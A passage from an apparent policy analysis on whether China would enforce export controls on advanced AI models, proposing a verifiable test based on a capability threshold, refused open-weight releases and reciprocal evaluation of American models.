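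China increasingly uses export controls as a weapon in trade disputes, which would be a further difficulty for an agreement with the United States. On 5 August 2026 it tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States in response to American restrictions on Chinese products. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a note by a Japanese export control organisation, quotes the commerce ministry as saying that it had no choice but to retaliate. China had suspended some mineral controls the year before, when relations improved. A promise about AI made at a summit might last only as long as good relations do. China did keep most of its 1997 promise on Iran after relations soured, but by then it had little to gain from breaking that promise.

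On this evidence, China would very probably block the sale of a valuable AI company or technology to an American buyer. It would probably also stop an open release that its own security officials considered dangerous to China. It is much less likely to hold back a profitable model because American officials consider it dangerous, unless they convince their Chinese counterparts or offer something substantial in return.

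### What a first test could look like

A good test of China's willingness to enforce controls would be a case where a Chinese company wanted to publish a model and the government had a reason to stop it other than keeping the model from an American rival. Another blocked takeover would add little to the evidence from the Manus case.

The two governments would first need to agree on a threshold and publish it. The threshold might be the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in a fixed set of well-defended programs without human help. Existing Chinese practice would let evaluators abroad check whether a model meets it. The October draft does not restrict API access, so a company could sell access to such a model while keeping its weights private, and the evaluators could test it through the API. The model's safeguards would still be in place during the test, so a model that reached the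 threshold anyway would certainly count.

China would refuse to license a model's open release and announce the refusal, naming the model. The announcement matters because companies also keep weights private to make money, so without it outsiders could not tell whether the government had acted. Outsiders could then watch the download sites for an agreed period, perhaps a year. If the weights appeared, China would have six months to investigate and publish the result, including any penalty for the company. China has done something similar before, when it named three companies that it punished over chemical exports between 2006 and 2008.

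This would not reveal private transfers. To test how China responds to those, the United States could give it evidence that a Chinese company had installed a restricted model for a buyer under UN sanctions that both governments recognise, and see whether China publicly penalised the company. American officials gave China similar evidence about Li Fangwei for years without any visible result. China should find it easier to pursue a case against an AI developer, because the company would be large, well known and dependent on Chinese licences.

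Beijing would be unlikely to accept a test that applied only to Chinese models. The commerce ministry says it wants cooperation on AI based on equality and mutual benefit, and China has complained since the 1990s about supplier rules written without its participation. The United States would probably have to let Chinese evaluators test American models against the same threshold, and to keep the weights of any models that crossed it private.
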